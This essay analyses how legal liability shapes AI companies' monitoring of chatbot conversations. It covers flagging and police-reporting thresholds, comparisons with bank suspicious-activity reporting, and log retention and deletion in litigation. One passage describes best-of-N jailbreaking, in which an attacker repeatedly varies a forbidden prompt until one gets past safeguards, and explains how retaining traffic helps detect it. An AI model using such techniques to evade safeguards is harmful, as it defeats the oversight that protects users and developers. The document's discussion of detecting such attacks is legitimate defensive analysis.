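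Much of the visible change has been towards more monitoring, including Anthropic's 30-day storage requirement for some of its most capable models and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Both policies are consistent with this model of incentives. Misuse of a powerful AI model could do enormous damage, so V is high, and the developer can often prevent it by blocking the account, so a is high too. The temptation not to monitor should be strongest where the company can do little to help and a flag would be very damaging in court. Conversations about suicide may fit that description better than attempts to write malware.

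The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. A company would probably make such a decision on legal advice, which is normally privileged, and there would be no logs if the classifier was never built. Meta's four documents became known only because the company handed them over in a lawsuit and then failed to get them back.

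## How does legal exposure move the thresholds for flagging and reporting?

A company that keeps its classifier running has to decide how suspicious a conversation must look before the software flags it, and how suspicious before someone reports it to the police. Fear of lawsuits gives the company a reason to raise the flagging threshold, so that fewer records exist, and to lower the reporting threshold, so that fewer flagged conversations go unreported.

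In the Raine complaint, the parents say OpenAI's technology flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but only 23 scored above 90%. If a company set its flagging threshold at 90% and stored nothing below it, its log of the same conversations would contain 23 flags, and the steady rise in the weekly count would be much harder to see. That log would be easier for a lawyer to defend but less useful to a reviewer.

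A company can also have an innocent reason to raise the threshold. If its reviewers can read only 1,000 flags a week, it has little use for 5,000, and under the model in the previous section, the unread flags are a liability. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive the company had, because both produce the same log.

Legal exposure could raise or lower the separate threshold for human review, because both flags that nobody read and flags that reviewers dismissed can hurt the company in court.

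### When is a report to the police worth making?

The reporting threshold depends on how much the company loses from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a case is real, *c* the company's loss from a false report, and *D* the average loss it avoids by acting on a real case. *D* accounts for the chance that the police do nothing or arrive too late.

If the company reports, it loses *c* when the case turns out to be harmless, an average of (1 − *p*)*c*. If it stays silent, it forgoes *D* when the case is real, an average of *pD*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

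p > c / (c + D)

In the earlier model, a company that acted in time on a real case avoided a loss of $10 million, plus $2 million in added liability for leaving a recorded case unanswered. The table shows the threshold with and without that addition, and at $20 million, for two invented values of *c*.

| Cost of a false report | D = $10 million | D = $12 million | D = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
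| $100,000 | 0.99% | 0.83% | 0.50% |
| $10,000 | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

Even in the top row, the company should report people who are almost certainly harmless, because missing a real case costs it at least 100 times as much as a false report. Suppose its reviewers have 2,000 cases, each with a 0.7% chance of being real. The company would report none of them if *D* is $12 million, but all of them if *D* is $20 million. It would then be reporting about 14 dangerous people and 1,986 harmless ones to the police.

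Only the ratio of *c* to *D* matters, so cutting the cost of a false report to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the cost of a missed case by ten. A legislature can therefore get more reports without adding liability, by protecting companies that report in good faith.

Milder responses have lower thresholds because a mistake does less harm. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These steps may prevent some harm, but each also creates a record that the company was worried enough about the user to act.

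### 100,000 false alarms for 90 real cases

The probability that an unread flag is correct is usually well below a 1% threshold. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack this year. The company's classifier detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. That false-positive rate is far lower than the 1% in the earlier example of a million conversations, but only 90 of the roughly 100,090 flagged users are planning an attack, a precision of 0.09%.

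Real cases are 1,000 times rarer here than in the earlier example, so precision is a tenth of what it was, even though the classifier makes false alarms 100 times less often. If *c* is $100,000, the company would report all of these flags without reading them only if *D* exceeded about $111 million.

A company can afford to have people read the flags first. At five minutes each, the flags would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. It is less clear how well those reviewers can tell a planner from someone who is angry, joking or writing a novel. If they correctly dismiss 95% of the false flags and keep 90% of the real ones, 81 real cases and 5,000 false ones remain. The average remaining case has a 1.6% chance of being real, which is above every threshold in the table, so a company with no other information would report all 5,081 people. If the reviewers could dismiss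 99.9% of the false flags and still keep 90% of the real ones, the company would report about 181 people, and nearly half of them would be real.

Better review therefore protects far more harmless users than a modest change in liability would. In the first case, halving *D* from $20 million to $10 million would not spare any of the 5,000 users.

### What a court sees afterwards

If the company reports nobody and one of the 90 flagged planners carries out an attack, the jury will see the message, its score and photographs of the victims, but not the harmless people who were also flagged. There were roughly 1,100 of them for every real planner, and some wrote almost the same thing. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a message with one chance in a thousand of being serious can look like an obvious warning.

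In principle, negligence law should correct for this, because a company wasn't careless if reporting wasn't worthwhile on the information it had. But if juries consider only the flag that preceded an attack, the company pays however weak that flag was, and negligence works like strict liability for missed cases. The company doesn't face similar liability for mistaken reports, because needless police visits rarely lead to trials. This raises *D* for weak flags and leaves *c* unchanged.

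The company could defend itself with statistics showing how many accounts reached the same score that month, how many of them its staff read, and how many belonged to users who were later known to commit violence. This would tell the jury about the other accounts with that score without revealing anyone's conversations. However, the company would rarely learn what became of users it didn't report, so its count of harmless ones would be partly a guess. The statistics might also show that its staff left most flags unread.

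Hindsight is less of a problem when someone wrote down a judgement before the attack, as OpenAI's investigators allegedly did in the Tumbler Ridge case. The jury then doesn't need to reconstruct how the conversations looked at the time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI has loosened its standard for contacting the police. The earlier wording let reviewers refer a case that posed "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers looked for planning that was both credible and imminent and decided they hadn't found it. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave this account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting.

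The letter describes more flexible criteria, under which OpenAI can find a risk of imminent violence even if a user does not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under this protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The standard OpenAI published in April still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the main change is that reviewers can find such a risk when a user has revealed less.

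This is the change we would expect from legal exposure, but the timing makes the cause uncertain. OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so the shooting can't have been the only reason. The Raine lawsuit, filed in August 2025, may have contributed, and so may a wish to prevent attacks. OpenAI was also under political pressure, as the Canadian government had threatened to regulate chatbots if their makers couldn't show they had proper safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

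O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. The last promise concerns flagging rather than reporting. O'Leary didn't say whether the thresholds would go up or down, and OpenAI doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't check which way they move.

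Between July and September 2026, OpenAI sent law enforcement agencies more than 200 referrals, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Rijo points out that the figure comes without the number of users or conversations behind it, the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests, or any earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but without data on outcomes nobody can calculate their precision.

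At that rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, far fewer than the 5,081 in the example. If the example's other numbers were right and the 800 included all 90 detected planners, about one referral in nine would involve a real planner. So the total doesn't suggest that OpenAI is sending the police everything it finds. It also doesn't show that the threshold has fallen, since referrals could have risen because more people use ChatGPT.

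OpenAI reports far more often where the law requires it. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the rate of its other referrals. Much of the difference must come from the material, because an abuse image is usually illegal whatever the user intends, while a violent message may be harmless. But the comparison gives some idea of how a reporting duty could change the number of reports.

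The same page lists 794 government requests for user data in that half-year. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 for the previous half-year. The authorities approached OpenAI in these cases, so the counts don't measure its referral threshold. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026, in early 2027. That report may be a better source, but the company has not promised to include referrals by country or the number of bans.

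Anthropic has published less about its standard. Two of its referrals became public in 2026, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises news reports about them. In one case, on a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and as of early September he faced no charges.

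About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them and the company contacted the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa doesn't object to either report but criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold behind them. The two cases don't reveal it, because both users named a target and a weapon, which even a fairly strict standard would have caught, and because the public doesn't know which cases Anthropic decided not to report. The San Francisco case shows that a company's speed can also become evidence. If the man had attacked on the Monday, Anthropic's log would have contained a specific threat that was already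 three days old.

### Canada's proposed reporting guidelines

Canada has no law that requires AI companies to report violent users to the police, and the bill now before its Parliament wouldn't create one. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, would set up a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

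Under the bill, those guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This test seems much broader than OpenAI's standard. It doesn't require the risk to be imminent, and it requires only a suspicion of risk rather than a belief that violence is likely. A flag with a 1% chance of indicating a real threat might qualify, depending on how the Commission defines reasonable grounds.

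British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for mandatory reports of violent content, but Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, told her that the government preferred guidelines (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September Sharma also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). That month Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026) found it unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

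The bill is still in committee. Members expect to turn to amendments in the new year, and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Even a voluntary guideline could lower the reporting threshold. After an attack, the victims' lawyers could argue that a reasonable company would have followed it, which would raise *D* for every case the guideline covers. But the bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content, so a company that disliked the guideline could report everything it found but raise its flagging threshold so that it found less.

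Another part of the bill limits that option. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The service can't do this without detecting the intention, so it would have to do some monitoring. Companies would also have to tell the Commission how many times they notified the police, which agencies they notified, and what criteria they use to decide, if they have any. That would supply some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure.

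Critics worry about pressure in the other direction. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will make chatbot companies act defensively. The concern is reasonable for the bill's binding duties but applies less directly to police notifications, which fall under a guideline. A company might still treat the guideline as a duty to be safe.

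### Why banks report so much

Banks have faced this problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious-activity report when it suspects that a transaction above a certain size involves a crime. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes them available to police and other agencies.

Two rules protect the bank. The first, confidentiality, bars the bank from telling the customer about a report and requires it to refuse to produce the report in a private lawsuit, even under subpoena. The underlying account records remain open to discovery, so a fraud victim can still see the transfers but not what the bank told FinCEN about them. The second, immunity, prevents the customer from suing the bank for making the report or for not telling them about it. Neither rule protects the bank from government penalties if it fails to report.

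Immunity keeps *c*, the cost of a false report, low, while the penalties keep *D*, the cost of missing a real case, high. An AI company in the same position might have a *c* of $10,000 and a *D* of $12 million, which would put its threshold at 0.083%. The unread flags in the example have a precision of 0.090%, so reporting all 100,090 users unread would cost the company slightly less than reporting nobody. Reading the flags first would still be much cheaper. Reviewers who correctly dismissed 95% of the false flags would save the company $950 million, and the nine real cases they missed would cost it $108 million. The company would do better without reviewers only if a false report cost it less than about $1,100.

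*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks' reporting incentives affect the value of their reports. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and receives a high or low signal of money laundering. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if investigators later prove laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for a false report.

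Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. If filing a report costs $1,000 and the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases, a fine above $120,000 is enough to make the bank report high signals. A fine above about $8.9 million makes it report low signals too. Every transaction then comes with a report, and a reported transaction is no more suspicious than one picked at random. (These figures are invented, and they hold the government's investigation rate fixed, whereas in Takáts's model it responds to the reports.)

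Takáts concludes that fines should be moderate and that banks might need to pay a fee for each report. The fee would make banks consider the burden on investigators, since each weak report makes the others less useful. Takáts also finds, counterintuitively, that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be caught.

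The evidence that the threat of fines makes banks file too many uninformative reports is mixed. In the United States, Takáts found that fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This pattern fits the model but could have other causes. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. More pressure on a bank that has been reporting too little can evidently produce useful information.

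According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. FinCEN issued more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties. The FBI obtained 2,795 convictions of people linked to these reports or to routine reports of large cash transactions. That is about one conviction for every 1,700 suspicious-activity reports, but the ratio understates how many were useful, because other agencies also use the reports and many contribute to an investigation years later. Some kind of bank report started 11.7% of the tax authority's criminal investigations.

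A bank's report can wait in a database until an investigator searches for a name in it, so a useless one does limited damage. A report about a possible shooting is useful only if an officer acts on it quickly, often by going to someone's home. Police could not handle 4.8 million such reports, and the false ones would make the real ones less useful by delaying the response to them.

In Takáts's model, nobody can later verify what signal a bank received, so the government can't distinguish a bank that ignored strong evidence from one that had hardly any. An AI company, by contrast, can store the score, the conversation and the reviewer's reasons. If courts penalised silence only when those records justified a report, the company would have no legal reason to report weak cases. For this to work, the company would need to keep good records, and the court would have to judge the decision by what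 the company knew at the time.

### The cost to users

The company's *c* excludes most of the harm a false report does to the person reported. That person may lose an account, face armed police or spend time in jail. Others may hear about such cases and stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, so it couldn't direct them to help.

OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and it has cited the case as evidence that referrals work. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He hasn't been convicted, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI handed over only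 the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or following the chatbot's suggestions.

The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in jail for almost eight weeks. The public record doesn't show which, but OpenAI bore few of the consequences in either case.

If a false report costs the company $10,000 and costs the user and the police another $90,000, the right threshold at a *D* of $12 million is 0.83%, but the company will use 0.08%. It would report some people it should not. The company's *D* can also differ from society's. If an attack does $100 million of harm and reporting prevents one attack in ten, society's *D* is $10 million. If a court would find that the company had no duty to report, the company might save only a fraction of that by reporting, and would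 report too little.

Penalizing companies for careless reports would bring *c* closer to the real cost, much as Takáts's fee would for banks. But penalizing every report that turned out to be wrong would also judge reviewers in hindsight. Most reports of rare events will be wrong even if reviewers do their job well, so a fair penalty would have to depend on whether the reviewer had good reason for concern.

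Two ChatGPT users have also sued over the review stage, in a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI thus faces legal claims for reading too much, in addition to those from bereaved parents who say it read too little.

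The two kinds of claim don't necessarily conflict. AI companies may have people read chats for purposes other than safety, such as improving the model, and they could reduce that without reviewing fewer violence flags. Suppose a court awarded users $100 for each conversation that someone read without proper consent. Reading all 100,090 flags in the example would cost about $10 million. That is $111,000 for each real case, far less than a *D* of $12 million. Reading five million ordinary conversations would cost $500 million. Liability of $100 per conversation would give a company a strong reason to stop reading chats at random, but only a weak one to ignore the flags most likely to matter. It could reduce the remaining exposure by telling users plainly, before they type, when a person may read what they write.

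## How does legal exposure change what is logged and deleted?

A company can leave less evidence without changing its classifier thresholds, by changing what it logs about a conversation and how soon it deletes the log. Most such changes also have legitimate reasons, such as privacy or the cost of storage. But the details that would help an opposing lawyer are often the ones engineers and reviewers need, so a log that carries less legal risk is usually less useful for preventing harm.

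### Ways to leave less evidence

The simplest way for a company to reduce its legal exposure is to delete records sooner. Suppose a user writes about a grudge, the classifier misses the message, and the user attacks a neighbour five weeks later. If the company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, the neighbour's lawyer can't show the message to a jury, but the company's engineers can't study why the classifier missed it either.

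Missed cases are hard to find unless a reviewer can start from a known attack and look up what the attacker wrote, which requires that the text still exists. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier missed 10 real cases among about 990,000 that it didn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any.

A company can also store a yes-or-no flag and discard the score, so that a plaintiff can't show the jury a score of 0.97. Engineers then can't test a different threshold. Suppose a log holds 1,000 flags, of which 100 were real cases, and 600 of the flags scored between 0.5 and 0.7, with only five real cases among them. Engineers couldn't tell from the flags alone that raising the threshold to 0.7 would lift precision from 10% to about 24% while missing five real cases.

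Discarding scores protects a company less than it might seem to. A plaintiff who has the message can sometimes score it again, as Adam Raine's parents may have done with OpenAI's public moderation tool. The company also loses the low scores that would be its best defense when a plaintiff cites a weak flag. Just over half of Adam's flagged messages scored 50% or less, but OpenAI could not show this from a log that recorded flags without scores.

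A reviewer's written reasons can be more damaging in court than any classifier score. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat. If reviewers could only click "dismiss", "restrict" or "escalate", a plaintiff would get the decision but not the reasons for it. But a second reviewer who opened the same account a month later would have to start again, and engineers training the next classifier would not know whether a message was dismissed because it was fiction, because it was a joke or because it had no target. The company would also find it harder to prove that a wrong decision was an honest mistake.

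Some classifiers are language models that can write an explanation next to the score. A sentence such as "the user appears to be planning an attack on a neighbour" helps a reviewer who has hundreds of flags to read. A jury may also take it as a sign that the company understood the threat, even if no person ever saw it, so a cautious lawyer might want the software to leave it out.

Keeping monthly totals instead of account records removes evidence that the company had notice of a particular user, but it leaves evidence of general knowledge, which may be enough for a failure-to-warn claim. Totals are also hard to interpret. If self-harm flags rise by 4,000 in a month, the cause could be 4,000 people with one flag each or 100 people with 40 each. The company would want to respond very differently in each case, and it could not contact the 100 people because it would not know who they were.

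Scoring without storage reduces records the most, because the classifier reads a message, blocks it or lets it through, and keeps nothing. The preservation duty doesn't require a company to create records, so the company has nothing to hand over. OpenAI relied on this point in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which told customers with zero data retention that a court order to keep logs didn't affect them because the company had never stored their prompts or its answers. But a company that stores nothing can't measure its error rate on real traffic, reconstruct an incident or train a better classifier on its mistakes. It also couldn't tell a court that its chatbot had refused a user 1,800 times, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge litigation.

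The last method is to route findings through lawyers. Privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts they discuss. Routine classifier scores therefore stay open to discovery even if an engineer emails them to a lawyer. A study that a lawyer commissions after an attack, to advise the company on its liability, is more likely to be protected.

OpenAI has had some success with legal privilege. At a January 2026 hearing on the company's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated training data, Judge Sidney Stein said "it's not a good look" that OpenAI had wavered in its account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains that in February the court let OpenAI deny wilful infringement without giving up its lawyers' communications. Privilege can harm safety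 because the engineers who could fix a classifier may get the findings late, in a softened form or only by phone, as happened with the data-breach reports that Schwarcz and colleagues studied.

### Why Anthropic began to keep more

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in June 2026. It had offered some business customers zero data retention, but it withdrew that option for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) sets a minimum storage period of 30 days for these models. The change did not affect older models or consumer accounts.

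The reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. Each prompt may look only mildly suspicious on its own, so detecting that one person is making repeated attempts requires keeping the prompts long enough to compare them.

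A company that deletes traffic quickly can miss a slow attack. In an invented example, one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each suspicious request makes the odds that its sender is an attacker five times higher. The attacker sends one such request every five days. A company that keeps seven days of traffic never has more than two of these requests on record at once, which gives odds of 25 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.25%. A company that keeps 30 days has six, which gives odds of 15,625 to 9,999, or about 61%. The calculation treats the requests as independent evidence, which probably makes the 61% too high, since an honest security researcher might send all six.

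Anthropic also limits who can read stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access, and reviewers "cannot suppress or modify" it. Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them.

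The access log protects customers against snooping, but it is also a precise record of what people at Anthropic knew. If a plaintiff alleges that a reviewer read a threat and ignored it, the log can show whether anyone opened the conversation, when, and for how long. In a negligence case, proof that nobody looked may hurt the company as much as it helps. A company mainly concerned with minimising its legal exposure would probably not build such a log.

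The pressure to store less came from customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses found the retention requirement hard to reconcile with their use of sensitive information. Anthropic responded with a new arrangement, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that lets customers keep the stored traffic in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons, and send any flags to the customer's staff for review.

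Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic. But Anthropic has said that analysing each interaction separately and then immediately discarding the data is "not sufficient", so for these customers it is temporarily accepting a method it considers inadequate.

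Like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customer-held storage preserves the evidence but changes where it is kept. In US discovery, a company must produce records in its possession, custody or control, so a plaintiff may have to subpoena a bank separately if the bank holds its own logs. Warnings also go to the customer. If a bank's security team ignores an alert about a stolen password, the bank may have more to explain in court than Anthropic.

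### When does deletion break the law?

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept a record because it faced or expected a lawsuit, the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be restored or replaced. If a company deletes a user's message but the person suing can get another copy from the user's laptop, the deletion has no consequences under this rule.

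If the record really is gone and its loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures that do no more than repair the harm, such as letting the neighbour tell the jury about the deletion or stopping the company from arguing that the message was harmless. The judge can impose harsher measures only after finding that the company intended to keep the other side from using the record in the lawsuit. The judge may then tell jurors to presume that the record was bad for the company, or decide the case against it.

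This requirement of intent dates from December 2015. Before then, five federal appeals courts had held that negligence could be enough, at least in some circumstances, for a jury to assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. Allman (2024) describes the present standard as "specific intent". A company that loses records through carelessness therefore faces less legal risk than it once did.

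Rule 37(e) doesn't restrict deletion before a company expects a lawsuit. A company that decided years ago to delete scores after 30 days has broken no preservation duty, and neither has one that never stored them. Other laws may still apply. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, for example, is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Raine is in a California state court, which has its own rules, and the jury there may consider a party's wilful suppression of evidence.

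It is less clear how much a company must keep once people sue it regularly. After the Raines filed their complaint in August 2025, OpenAI could expect similar claims from other families, but it could not know which users' records they would need. The rule requires reasonable steps, which probably doesn't mean storing every self-harm score forever. A company that kept deleting the scores of users it knew had died would be in a much weaker position.

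Using an ordinary deletion setting can become misconduct during a lawsuit, as it did at Google. Google's internal chat messages disappeared after 24 hours if the history setting was off. After Epic Games and others sued Google over its Play app store, the company told employees to preserve relevant messages but left the setting under their control. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the ruling, Judge James Donato found that Google had left employees "largely on their own" to work out what was relevant to a complex case. Some employees kept their history off even after they were told to preserve relevant messages.

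Donato concluded that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process", according to MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023). He chose a fairly mild remedy, which *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes as a "permissive adverse inference instruction". It allowed jurors to assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google, but didn't require them to. The jurors found for Epic in December 2023, though it's unclear from the verdict how much the missing chats mattered.

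In a later case over Google's advertising business, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that the company's disregard of the rules on lost evidence and "its misuse of the attorney-client privilege may well be sanctionable". Bloomberg's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* (2025) reports that she saw no need for sanctions because she had already ruled for the government on the surviving evidence. An AI company that told reviewers to discuss flagged accounts only in disappearing chats, or to copy a lawyer into every message, would risk similar findings.

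### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Chatbot logs are harder for a court to deal with than Google's employee chats, because they contain users' private conversations, which those users may have asked the company to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

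In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI still had not told her whether it had done so or would do so without an order. She therefore ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

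Wang wanted to find out whether the deleted chats contained an unusually large share of the infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Stein, the district judge overseeing the litigation, upheld the preservation order in June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. The same reasoning could apply to safety records, since someone planning an attack has an obvious reason to delete the conversation.

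OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the logs of certain accounts. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored chats, which date from April to September 2025.

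Keeping logs and handing them over are separate obligations. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million but then proposed to search those and produce only the ones involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought that the small sample, the removal of identities and a court order restricting access protected them well enough. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) adds that he distinguished these users from people whose phones the authorities tapped, because the users had shared their words with OpenAI voluntarily.

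OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with about 19 billion redactions, more than 1,200 for each of some 15 million conversations. Wang called the redacted sample "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A developer can therefore limit the first request for its logs and still face a much larger one.

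In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying billions of conversations and compressing tens of billions more. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, so that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chosen for the sample. They also say OpenAI claimed it couldn't search its logs when it had already searched some of them, including soon after the first lawsuit, when it looked for examples the Times had cited. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and says it has spent millions of dollars producing records. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

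The allegation about compression is weaker than the one about deletion. Rule 37(e) concerns information that a party can't restore, and OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations from compressed storage, so compression evidently made conversations harder to search but didn't destroy them. The plaintiffs designed some of their requests so that they wouldn't have to prove intent. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, partly to repair the harm. But they also want a jury instruction about the billions of deleted conversations, under the part of the rule that requires intent.

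They also invoke the court's inherent authority, its general power to control a case, but that may not let them avoid the rule. According to the official note to the 2015 version, reproduced by the blog e-Discovery Team, the rule "forecloses reliance on inherent authority or state law" in deciding when courts should use certain measures for lost electronic records.

### Did the company delete for privacy or to avoid evidence?

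A company rarely writes down that it is deleting records to frustrate a lawsuit, so a judge usually has to infer its purpose. Suppose two AI companies both delete self-harm scores after 30 days. One adopted the rule in 2024 after a privacy review, published it, applied it to every kind of score, and suspends it for any account involved in a dispute. The other cut the period from two years to 30 days, only for self-harm scores, two weeks after its first lawsuit over a suicide. It still keeps records of its chatbot's refusals for five years.

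The second company's timing is suspicious, but its choice of which records to keep may be worse. Refusal records raise the same privacy concerns as flag records, so privacy doesn't explain why the company keeps only the refusal records, which help its defence. Its lawyers would need another explanation, perhaps that refusal records take up less space or contain no text.

A judge can also ask, as Wang did in January 2025, whether the company considered ways to protect users without destroying the evidence. A company can remove names, lock the records in a separate store and restrict access to a few lawyers, as OpenAI eventually did. If it rejects all of these options and keeps deleting, it has a harder time convincing a court that privacy was its main concern.

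If the News Plaintiffs are right that OpenAI searched its logs when that suited it, a court may give less weight to OpenAI's claims that searching was impractical. This wouldn't prove that OpenAI deleted anything in bad faith, since a company can exaggerate how hard a search would be and still delete chats because its users asked it to.

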